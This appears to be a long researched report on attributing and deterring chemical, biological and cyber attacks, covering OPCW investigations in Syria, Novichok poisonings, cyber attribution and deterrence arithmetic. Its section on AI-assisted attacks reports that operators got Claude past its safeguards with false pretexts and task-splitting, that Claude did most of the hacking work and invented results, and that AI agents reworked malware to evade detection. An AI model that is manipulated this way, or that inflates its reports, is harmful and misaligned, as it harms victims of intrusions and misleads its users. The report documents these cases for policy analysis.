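| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, since 2018 | The OPCW, once its fact-finders have confirmed an attack | Depends on voluntary cooperation | Yes, for attacks in Syria | A host that refuses entry |
| OPCW technical assistance | A member that asks for help | Whatever that member provides | Normally it only identifies the chemical | Nobody asking |

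### Investigations through the United Nations

Any UN member can report an alleged chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General, who may send a team to investigate and then reports the results to all members. The UN has no permanent team. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the UN calls on them when needed, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. If the country concerned has joined the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW investigates chemical attacks instead.

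UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General's Mechanism* lists three investigations under the current rules, all concerning chemical weapons: Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and Syria in 2013. The Secretary-General set up the Syrian mission in March 2013, but arguments over access kept the inspectors out until August. They had been in Damascus for three days when rockets carrying sarin hit nearby Ghouta. The inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not include identifying who had used it.

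Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a country that believes another is breaking the convention can submit a complaint with its evidence to the Security Council, which may order an investigation. No country filed a complaint until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. But the United States could have vetoed an investigation of itself, as could Russia or China.

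The Council did agree for a while on Syria's chemical weapons. In August 2015 it created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to identify the perpetrators as far as feasible. UNODA says no earlier investigation by either organisation had this task. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* notes that they also blamed the Islamic State group for using mustard gas.

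Russia, Assad's ally, first vetoed the investigation's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the finding on Khan Sheikhoun came out. It vetoed two further attempts in November, and the investigation ended. Russia complained, among other things, that the investigators had not visited Khan Sheikhoun. They had decided not to go because they judged the trip too dangerous.

No member of the OPCW has a veto. When members cannot agree, a two-thirds majority can decide, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. Russia could therefore no longer stop the investigation. The new Investigation and Identification Team may take up only Syrian cases in which the OPCW's fact-finders have found that an attack took place or probably did, and on which the joint investigation had reached no conclusion. The team cannot compel anyone to give evidence,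 and Assad's government made its work much harder by refusing to let it into the country.

### From a gas cylinder to a culprit

The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), covers one attack, from the first samples to a finding. On the evening of 1 October 2016, people in Kafr Zeita, a rebel-held town north of the city of Hama, heard a helicopter and then an impact without a loud explosion. Some smelled something like chlorine cleaning products and saw a dark yellow cloud spread through the valley. Thirty-five people received hospital treatment, and nobody died.

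The next morning, first responders photographed a ruptured yellow gas cylinder. The OPCW's fact-finders obtained it in April 2017 and concluded in January 2022 that somebody had used it as a weapon. The identification team began its own investigation in March 2024.

Markings on the cylinder showed that a Chinese company had made it in 2001 to hold chlorine. To check whether chlorine had escaped from it, the team took 12 new samples of rust, paint and brass. Rust from the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from the body. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with this type of paint was 21 times as concentrated near the neck as further down. Both results suggest the gas came out of the top.

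Assad's government denied all chemical attacks, so the team also considered whether rebels had staged this one. The cylinder's broken brass valve looked red-brown in a photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas turned brass red-brown within half an hour, while bleach turned it black-green. On a cylinder from a later attack, corrosion had covered the red-brown surface within 14 days. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have leaked recently, and the team knew of no other recent chlorine attack nearby that rebels could have taken it from.

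The dents suggested that the cylinder had been dropped from an aircraft. According to a ballistics expert, it hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. The sides of the valley are at most 30 metres high, and an object dropped from that height lands at about 24 metres per second. Over 40,000 simulated drops left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or an aeroplane flying very slowly at no more than 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

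The team then looked for the helicopter's base among 13 airfields within range. Rebels held six of them but flew no crewed aircraft, and another was too close to the front. Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter, the Mi-8/17, at only four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five people who tracked aircraft to warn of air raids, pointed to Hama. The team concluded that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian air force and was controlled by the Tiger Forces, a unit fighting to keep the rebels out of Hama.

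The evidence for the exact base is the weakest part of the case. Hama's flight records, which Syria's new government supplied in September 2025, show no such helicopter taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its records, but that would only explain why there is no record of the flight. The team could not authenticate recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the base, and it never visited Kafr Zeita. It also relied partly on similarities to attacks it had already blamed on the air force.

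The case against the air force is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the exact base. Only Syrian and Russian forces controlled the airspace over the town that evening, and the team found nothing to suggest that Russia had carried out the attack.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe a finding. Many international fact-finding bodies use this standard. The International Criminal Court requires it for an arrest warrant but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. "Reasonable grounds" does not correspond to a fixed percentage, so a government that retaliates only when it is 90% sure has to read the evidence and judge for itself.

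Most of this work reduced the denominator in the formula for β, the probability of a suspect's guilt. The team raised the probability of one explanation by eliminating others, such as a staged attack, a rocket or an aeroplane. The team is not a court and does not decide who is criminally liable or whether Syria broke the treaty.

### The findings so far

By January 2026 the team had published five reports, none of them in 2025. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the first report's findings on three attacks in one week. Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) covers the second.

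| Report | Attack | Weapon | Blamed on | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force | At least 16 |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine, dropped on a hospital | Syrian air force | At least 30 |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force | At least 60 |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | At least 12 |
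| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 43 killed, dozens more affected |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | At least 11 |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 35 injured |

The finding against Islamic State is some evidence that the team did not automatically blame Assad. But these seven attacks are a small fraction of the at least 336 that the Global Public Policy Institute counted. An officer ordering another chlorine attack had little reason to expect an official finding about it, and even less to expect one soon. The Kafr Zeita report appeared more than nine years after the attack and a year after Assad lost power.

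### What happened to Syria

When the first report came out, the OPCW's director-general said that further action was up to the organisation, the UN Secretary-General and the international community, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog*. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that in July 2020 the OPCW's members gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members took away its right to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office.

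No member had ever received such a penalty, according to Newsday, but it was mild, since Syria remained a member and could still attend meetings. For a government fighting for survival, C, the harm from punishment, was close to zero. The air strikes of 2017 and 2018 did more harm, but they did not depend on these findings. The United States and its allies struck within days of the attacks at Khan Sheikhoun and Douma, and the official finding on Douma came nearly five years later.

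Syria's position at the OPCW changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and archives, and in June 2026 it added previously hidden facilities and munitions to Syria's declaration. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the OPCW's staff were still unresolved at the end of June, so Syria had not met the original conditions for regaining its rights. But the OPCW members' decision *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had allowed the Executive Council to restore them earlier if there was enough progress.

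The OPCW Executive Council reinstated Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar drafted the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "change in circumstances". Restoring the rights before Syria had met every condition gave other governments some reason to believe that cooperation brings relief. American threats against Assad lacked that kind of assurance.

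Syria's new government has much better evidence than the OPCW could gather from abroad. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, reports for the state news agency that the documents cover how the programme made, stored and moved its chemicals, and who ordered attacks. The government also supplied lists of witnesses. Deeb (2026), in *Syria chemical weapons partnership could strengthen accountability, center says*, reports that a Syrian documentation centre has about 6,000 records of aircraft movements and orders received from air bases, as well as recordings of pilots.

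Records like these might fill the gap left by Hama's flight log. Investigators will still have to authenticate them because they come from the side that defeated Assad.

Syria is also moving towards trials. In September 2026, CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that the country was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme. Abdulghany (2026), who directs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should not charge any detainee with chemical weapons crimes unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A court has a harder task than the OPCW's team because it must connect an attack to a person, not just to an air force. On 1 December, Ali (2026) reported in *Syria's chemical weapons victims* that lawyers and rights advocates were still calling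 for accountability and reparations.

Some suspects are abroad, including Assad, who fled to Russia. French judges issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023 over the attacks of August 2013. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because Assad was still head of state when the judges issued it, and judges then issued a new one. Dozens of countries have also formed a partnership against impunity for chemical attacks, which collects and shares information on those responsible. The partnership backed the fifth report, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026), and Syria has since joined.

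A possible trial years later may threaten officers more than a lost vote threatens their government. But a trial depends on their side losing power, so an officer who believes that chlorine will help prevent this has a reason to use it.

Inspectors and Syrian teams are destroying what they find. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs as the first such effort since 2014. Abdulghany warns that destroying weapons urgently could eliminate evidence unless the teams first document the sites and preserve samples. He also cites an OPCW estimate that it will need about an additional €12.3 million for 2027. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, which puts this work at risk.

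### The poisonings of Skripal and Navalny

When the victim of a poisoning was in Europe, European governments named the culprit themselves and asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical was used.

In March 2018 a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet scientists had developed, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later, Britain's prime minister said it was highly likely that Russia was responsible. Over 20 countries expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, most of them before the end of the month. At Britain's request, the OPCW took its own samples, and on 12 April it confirmed the British identification of the chemical but did not say where the chemical came from.

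Russia denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council voted down. In September British prosecutors charged two men, whom the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020, and his family had him moved to a hospital in Berlin. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok agent. Germany asked for help from the OPCW, which confirmed the result from its own samples. In October the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute. Russia again denied responsibility.

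Navalny returned to Russia, went to prison and died there in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that the samples had left Russia secretly and that Russian officials dismissed the announcement as "necro-propaganda".

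In the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026), the governments say the tests "conclusively" confirmed the toxin, but call poisoning only "highly likely" to be the cause of death. They blame Russia because Navalny died in its custody, so it had the means, motive and opportunity. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but outsiders have to trust that nobody tampered with the samples in transit.

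The five governments said they were reporting Russia to the OPCW (Michigan Public, 2026), but the OPCW's powers here are limited. The 2018 decision allows its director-general to help identify the culprits if a country is investigating a chemical attack on its own territory, but here that country would be Russia. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which the Executive Council can stop only by a three-quarters majority. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. One danger is that an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused.

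If these accusations are right, the response to Salisbury did not stop Russia from poisoning Navalny twice, even though the governments had quickly identified Russia as responsible and punished it within weeks. In the earlier inequality, a and r were high, but C was probably too small. The use of a rarer poison on a prisoner may mean that somebody was trying harder to avoid detection, or only that a prison offered an easier opportunity.

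### Why biological attacks are harder to investigate

The UN would investigate a biological attack through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the only international means of doing so apart from a Security Council inquiry. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) reports that the UN has been preparing with courses, held in late 2025, on managing a biological crime scene and on taking and transporting infectious samples. But the mechanism's experts have other jobs, and none has yet investigated a real biological attack under the current rules.

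Negotiators once tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention powers closer to the OPCW's. Their planned protocol would have included a mechanism for investigating alleged attacks, but the talks failed to reach consensus (United Nations, 2004). The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets.

The talks have not produced a replacement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing State Biological Weapons Risks* says the convention still has no robust way to assess compliance, has a small budget and makes decisions by consensus, which can stall progress. In December 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its compliance and verification arrangements. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration wanted to use artificial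 intelligence to help enforce the ban. AI could help investigators notice suspicious activity, but it would not give them the right to enter a laboratory.

NTI proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the UN Secretary-General's office. It would quickly investigate the source of serious outbreaks of unknown origin, which might be natural, accidental or deliberate. An investigation could start without an accusation. The existing mechanism starts when a government reports that somebody may have used a weapon, which few governments would want to do in the first weeks of an epidemic.

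NTI summarises the case for it in an article by Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane. They also want a system that imposes consequences on states caught developing or using biological weapons. NTI brought experts and diplomats together to work out the details in 2022 and 2023, but it now describes the project as a past effort that helped shape thinking about future mechanisms.

Such a body could have begun work on COVID-19 without anyone having to call the outbreak an attack. Its experts might have asked for samples from live animals at the Huanan market before the traces disappeared, though they would still have needed China's permission to collect them.

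## Has tracing cyberattacks deterred them?

Governments have publicly blamed one another for many cyberattacks, so there is far more evidence on whether tracing attacks prevents them than there is in biology. Much of the forensic evidence is also on victims' own machines, which they can examine without anyone's permission. Even so, officials long treated attribution as the main obstacle to deterrence. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) quotes William Lynn, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally does not. Egloff and Smeets note in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have since become better at attribution and have traced much of the significant activity.

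### From a hacked machine to a government

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe the clues that connect these three.

| Clue | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | US prosecutors cited the domain name servers that five Chinese officers used | Attackers can hijack other people's computers |
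| Code | The spying program Duqu shared rare modules with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | Many groups use the same common tools |
| Working hours | The five officers' malware went quiet at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, Shanghai time | Easy to fake |
| Language | The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang | Fairly easy to fake |
| Mistakes | A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to switch on the software that hid his address | Careful attackers make fewer |
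| Secret intelligence | After break-ins at US agencies in 1998, analysts checked overhead images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment | Publishing it can expose the source |
| Motive and means | Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to test it on, which few governments could get | Investigators may see the motive they expect |

Investigators of cyberattacks often have to identify a hacker before they can identify the organisation behind the attack. They can recognise a bomber as Israeli from its type and flight path without knowing the pilot's name, but hackers have no visible markings to show whom they work for. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed the nickname "cpyy" in several break-ins. Registration records connected it to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder labelled "office". Military hats and buildings in the pictures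 led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators can often use the files an intruder left behind to establish how the intruder got in, but establishing who ordered the intrusion, and why, requires more judgement. They also argue that "attribution is what states make of it". A government decides how much to spend on an investigation, largely according to the damage. It also decides when the evidence is good enough to act on and how much to reveal. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible and helps other potential victims protect themselves, but the government may lose a source.

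### A wrong suspect, a missed attack and a false flag

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers. Some of the connections ran through the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, an investigation known as Solar Sunrise traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had coached them. Iraq's obvious motive had made weak technical evidence look stronger, and a government that had retaliated against Iraq in the first week would have hit the wrong target. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a crisis political events can move faster than investigators.

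Stuxnet, a program that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant wear out and break, is an example of a missed attack. For a long time the Iranians thought the machines were simply failing, so they could not have retaliated. Security companies analysed the program only in 2010, though versions of it had existed since at least November 2005. The list of suspects was then short, because the program used four or five previously unknown software flaws and whoever wrote it knew the plant's equipment in detail. Most experts blame the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it.

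The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was a false flag. During the opening ceremony, malware disrupted the Games' wireless network, website and ticketing. Part of the malware matched code from a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea was a plausible suspect. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then found that a hidden record of how the program had been built did not fit the program itself, because someone had copied the record from the North Korean malware. Within weeks of the attack, American officials were privately blaming Russian military intelligence, and US prosecutors charged its officers in 2020. Russia had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the Russian flag over doping.

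This false flag failed because the forgers made a mistake. Nobody knows how many better forgeries have succeeded, so the known cases probably make attribution look more reliable than it is.

### What naming the culprits has achieved

Public exposure can interrupt a hacking operation. When the security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication, according to Rid and Buchanan. The people behind Careto dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Two other groups withdrew even though Kaspersky had not named a country. But NetTraveler's operators moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on. Some of these groups seem to have worried less about being identified than about losing their tools and access, which they could replace.

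The best evidence that punishment deters cyberattacks also involves China. In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the unit that Mandiant had exposed, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal such secrets to help its companies. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may have contributed to it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The threats may have worked for a few years, or Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect.

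The response to NotPetya, a far more destructive attack, tested whether punishment deters attackers. On 27 June 2017, attackers distributed malware through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying could not restore them. The malware soon spread beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at companies including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

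In February 2018, almost eight months later, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. The United States sanctioned Russian military intelligence and some of its officers in March, partly for NotPetya. The European Union sanctioned the unit responsible in July 2020. That October, US prosecutors charged six officers, none of whom has stood trial. The charges covered NotPetya, the Olympics attack and other operations, including attempts to hack the bodies investigating the Salisbury poisoning.

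In the earlier inequality, a (the chance of being identified) was high and r (the chance that punishment follows) turned out to be high, but C (the harm from punishment) was small. A foreign arrest warrant does little harm to an officer who stays in Russia. The Olympics attack came six days before the public accusation over NotPetya, so the accusation could not have prevented it. But after the accusation, the same unit tried to cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine blamed it for disabling the country's largest mobile phone network in December 2023. By then Russia was waging a full-scale war and was under much heavier sanctions for it, so further sanctions over hacking would have made little difference.

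No Russian cyberattack since NotPetya has caused comparable damage around the world. Fear of punishment may be one reason. But NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which gave the attackers a reason to be more careful regardless of foreign threats.

Broader evidence is scarce. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 study for the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel and Mott say it is unclear whether deterrence measures have reduced attacks. Counting incidents would not settle the question, since a rising total may only mean that investigators are finding more of them. Hurel and Mott recommend faster and more varied responses, including to intrusions too minor to count as a use of force. Rid and Buchanan warned that states may stop fearing exposure if it has few consequences.

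### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that breaks into American infrastructure, apparently to be able to disrupt it later. Microsoft and Western governments exposed the group in May 2023. At the end of that year, the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers that the hackers used to disguise their traffic. A joint government advisory of February 2024, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, formally attributed the intrusions to China. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years, and quotes a security researcher saying that it "digs in even deeper when exposed".

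Later findings support this observation. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that the security company Dragos found the group kept attacking utilities through 2025 and that investigators may never find some of the breaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* that another network of hacked routers connected with the group had doubled to 1,500 by June 2026. It was searching for software flaws within hours of their disclosure.

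In October 2026 researchers at the telecoms company Lumen revealed a third network, "Silent Train". It had been operating since late 2023, about when the FBI was clearing the earlier routers, according to *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* (Loupia, 2026). Each chain of relays lasted a few hours and then vanished without trace. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used Silent Train to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the intrusions had also affected Energy Department sites.

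The FBI continues to seize such tools. That October it seized seven web domains connected with the tools of another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon (Markovic, 2026, *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks*). These seizures work more like denial than punishment, because they raise k (the cost of attacking) and lower s (the chance of success) until the group has rebuilt. They also tend to come late. An earlier Flax Typhoon network ran from May 2020 until September 2024, according to Lawfare.

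Salt Typhoon, a separate group, spies on telephone companies. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links it to China's Ministry of State Security. The group broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, seeking phone records and intelligence on senior American officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely escaped because it caught the intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre near Seattle.

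The United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon in January 2025, and the FBI later offered a reward of up to $10 million for information. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had dropped plans for sanctions on the ministry itself to protect a trade truce. If so, the United States knew whom to punish but judged the risk to the truce too great.

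They had also neglected their defences. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government was warned four years ago that weaknesses in the telephone networks were "perilous". In August 2026 a bipartisan congressional report found that three Chinese state telecoms companies still had equipment and network links in the United States, despite years of efforts to remove them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

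Neither campaign shows that China would switch off American power or water. Salt Typhoon is espionage, which most large states practise and few expect threats to stop. Volt Typhoon's intrusions have continued despite exposure, but the group has not used them for major sabotage. China may be holding back because it fears retaliation, or because it is saving its access for a war over Taiwan.

### Are the largest attacks the easiest to deter?

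Lindsay's 2015 article *Tipping the Scales* argues that frequent small attacks are weak evidence about whether deterrence works against big ones. A valuable target is usually harder to break into, so the attacker needs more preparation and has more chances to make a revealing mistake. After a serious attack, the victim will also spend more on finding the culprit and accept greater losses to punish them. Attackers can therefore be expected to keep their attacks too small to make retaliation likely, which would explain why minor intrusions are common and crippling ones rare.

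Invented figures show the pattern. B is what success is worth to the attacker, and the chance of success is 0.5 in each case.

| Attack | B | Expected gain | a | r | C | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small theft | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | Attack |
| Costly disruption | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 200 | 30 | Attack |
| National blackout | 500 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,440 | Hold back |

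The blackout is worth fifty times as much to the attacker as the theft, but its expected punishment is 1,440 times as large. An observer who saw only the thefts and disruptions would conclude that deterrence had failed, although it had prevented the worst attack. If Lindsay is right, cyber deterrence is most useful against attacks that could cause a global catastrophe.

Attackers who use blackmail have to say what they want, and the demand reveals something about their interests even if they hide their names. The defender may be able to threaten those interests before it knows exactly who the attackers are. This doesn't help against an attacker who wants only to cause damage.

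NotPetya seems to count against Lindsay's argument, because it was among the most destructive cyberattacks ever and nothing deterred it. The argument could still hold if the attackers meant to harm Ukraine and did not foresee how far the program would spread. But it would then cover only attackers who can predict the damage, and malware that copies itself is hard to control. Salt Typhoon suggests another limit. Investigators traced this enormous attack, but the punishment was light because the victims lost secrets rather than power or lives. Deterrence therefore depends on how much harm the victim will fight over, which may be quite different from the number of companies hacked.

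War weakens the argument further. In the blackout example, a × r is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose the two countries are already fighting, and the attacker expects a 60% chance of equally heavy punishment even if it leaves the power grid alone. Attacking the grid then adds only (0.72 − 0.6) × 2,000 = 240 to the expected punishment, slightly less than the expected gain of 250, so the attack goes ahead. Volt Typhoon's access would be most useful to China in this situation.

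Another, simpler explanation for the lack of crippling attacks is that they are difficult and few governments have wanted to carry one out. The record so far fits both explanations. They would lead to different predictions if attacks became much easier while the threat of punishment stayed the same, and AI may be bringing that about.

### When human attackers use AI

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The report describes the group's method in detail but does not give the evidence for blaming China.

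The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

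People still chose the targets and decided what to steal, so there was somebody to deter. Break-ins that AI agents start on their own initiative are a different problem. But AI lowers k, the cost of preparing an attack. An attack with an expected gain of 38 and an expected punishment of 32 is not worth making if it costs 10 to prepare, but it becomes worth making if that cost falls to 1.

AI also weakens several of the clues in the first table. The group in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on standard, freely available tools that many others use, and software agents can work at any hour, on any day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using stolen access keys to AI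 services. His traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners, so they at first appeared responsible for it. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it.

Losing sophistication as a clue matters because it used to keep the list of suspects short. Suppose only four groups could have carried out an attack, and one has a strong motive that makes it five times as likely to be guilty as each of the other three. The probability of its guilt is 5/(5 + 3), or about 63%. If AI gives ten more groups the same ability, and each is as likely to be guilty as those three, the probability falls to 5/(5 + 13), or about 28%. A defender who requires at least 60% confidence to retaliate would no longer do so.

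An attacker who uses a company's AI service gives that company a record of their requests. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha and identified two of them as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. This identifies the attackers in unusual detail, but it doesn't establish whether a government ordered the operation.

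Other companies can still trace AI-assisted attacks without such records. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky linked attacks using two AI hacking platforms to Chinese groups. But attackers can avoid leaving records with an AI company by running an open-source model on their own computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open-source ones. The AI companies' evidence may therefore come mostly from the less careful attackers.

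## Can states be deterred from secret biological weapons programmes?

A secret biological weapons programme may harm nobody for decades and leave outsiders with nothing to investigate, whereas a cyberattack leaves its victim with damaged computers to examine. A threat that deters a state from using a biological weapon may also not deter it from building one.

| What a state might do | What might deter it | What the threat depends on |
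|---|---|---|
| Build a weapon in secret | Punishment for having a programme | Outsiders discovering the programme |
| Use it secretly | Punishment for the attack | Investigators tracing the attack |
| Use it openly | Retaliation, or defences that make the attack pointless | The attacker's belief in the retaliation or the defences |

The risk of exposure accumulates each year a secret programme runs. If outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing it each year, they have about a 54% chance of doing so within 15 years, but only a 14% chance within three. A leader who is thinking about the next crisis may worry only about the short-term risk.

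### The Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Before the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons under cover of civilian medical and agricultural research. By the 1980s the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

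Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. American counter-intelligence was feeding Soviet spies false reports about American weapons research, which may have encouraged this mistake. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

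A state that thinks its rival is cheating has less reason to comply, since compliance would leave it facing the rival's weapons with none of its own. Four researchers from the UN's disarmament research institute, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, point to the same pattern earlier in the century, when patchy reports of German sabotage against animals in the First World War helped interest several other states in biological weapons.

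On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock in the region do catch anthrax and people can get it from eating them. The KGB removed hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples suggesting that the victims had inhaled the spores. The United States questioned Moscow about the outbreak in 1980, but Western scientists disagreed for years about the cause. Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat explanation to American audiences in 1988.

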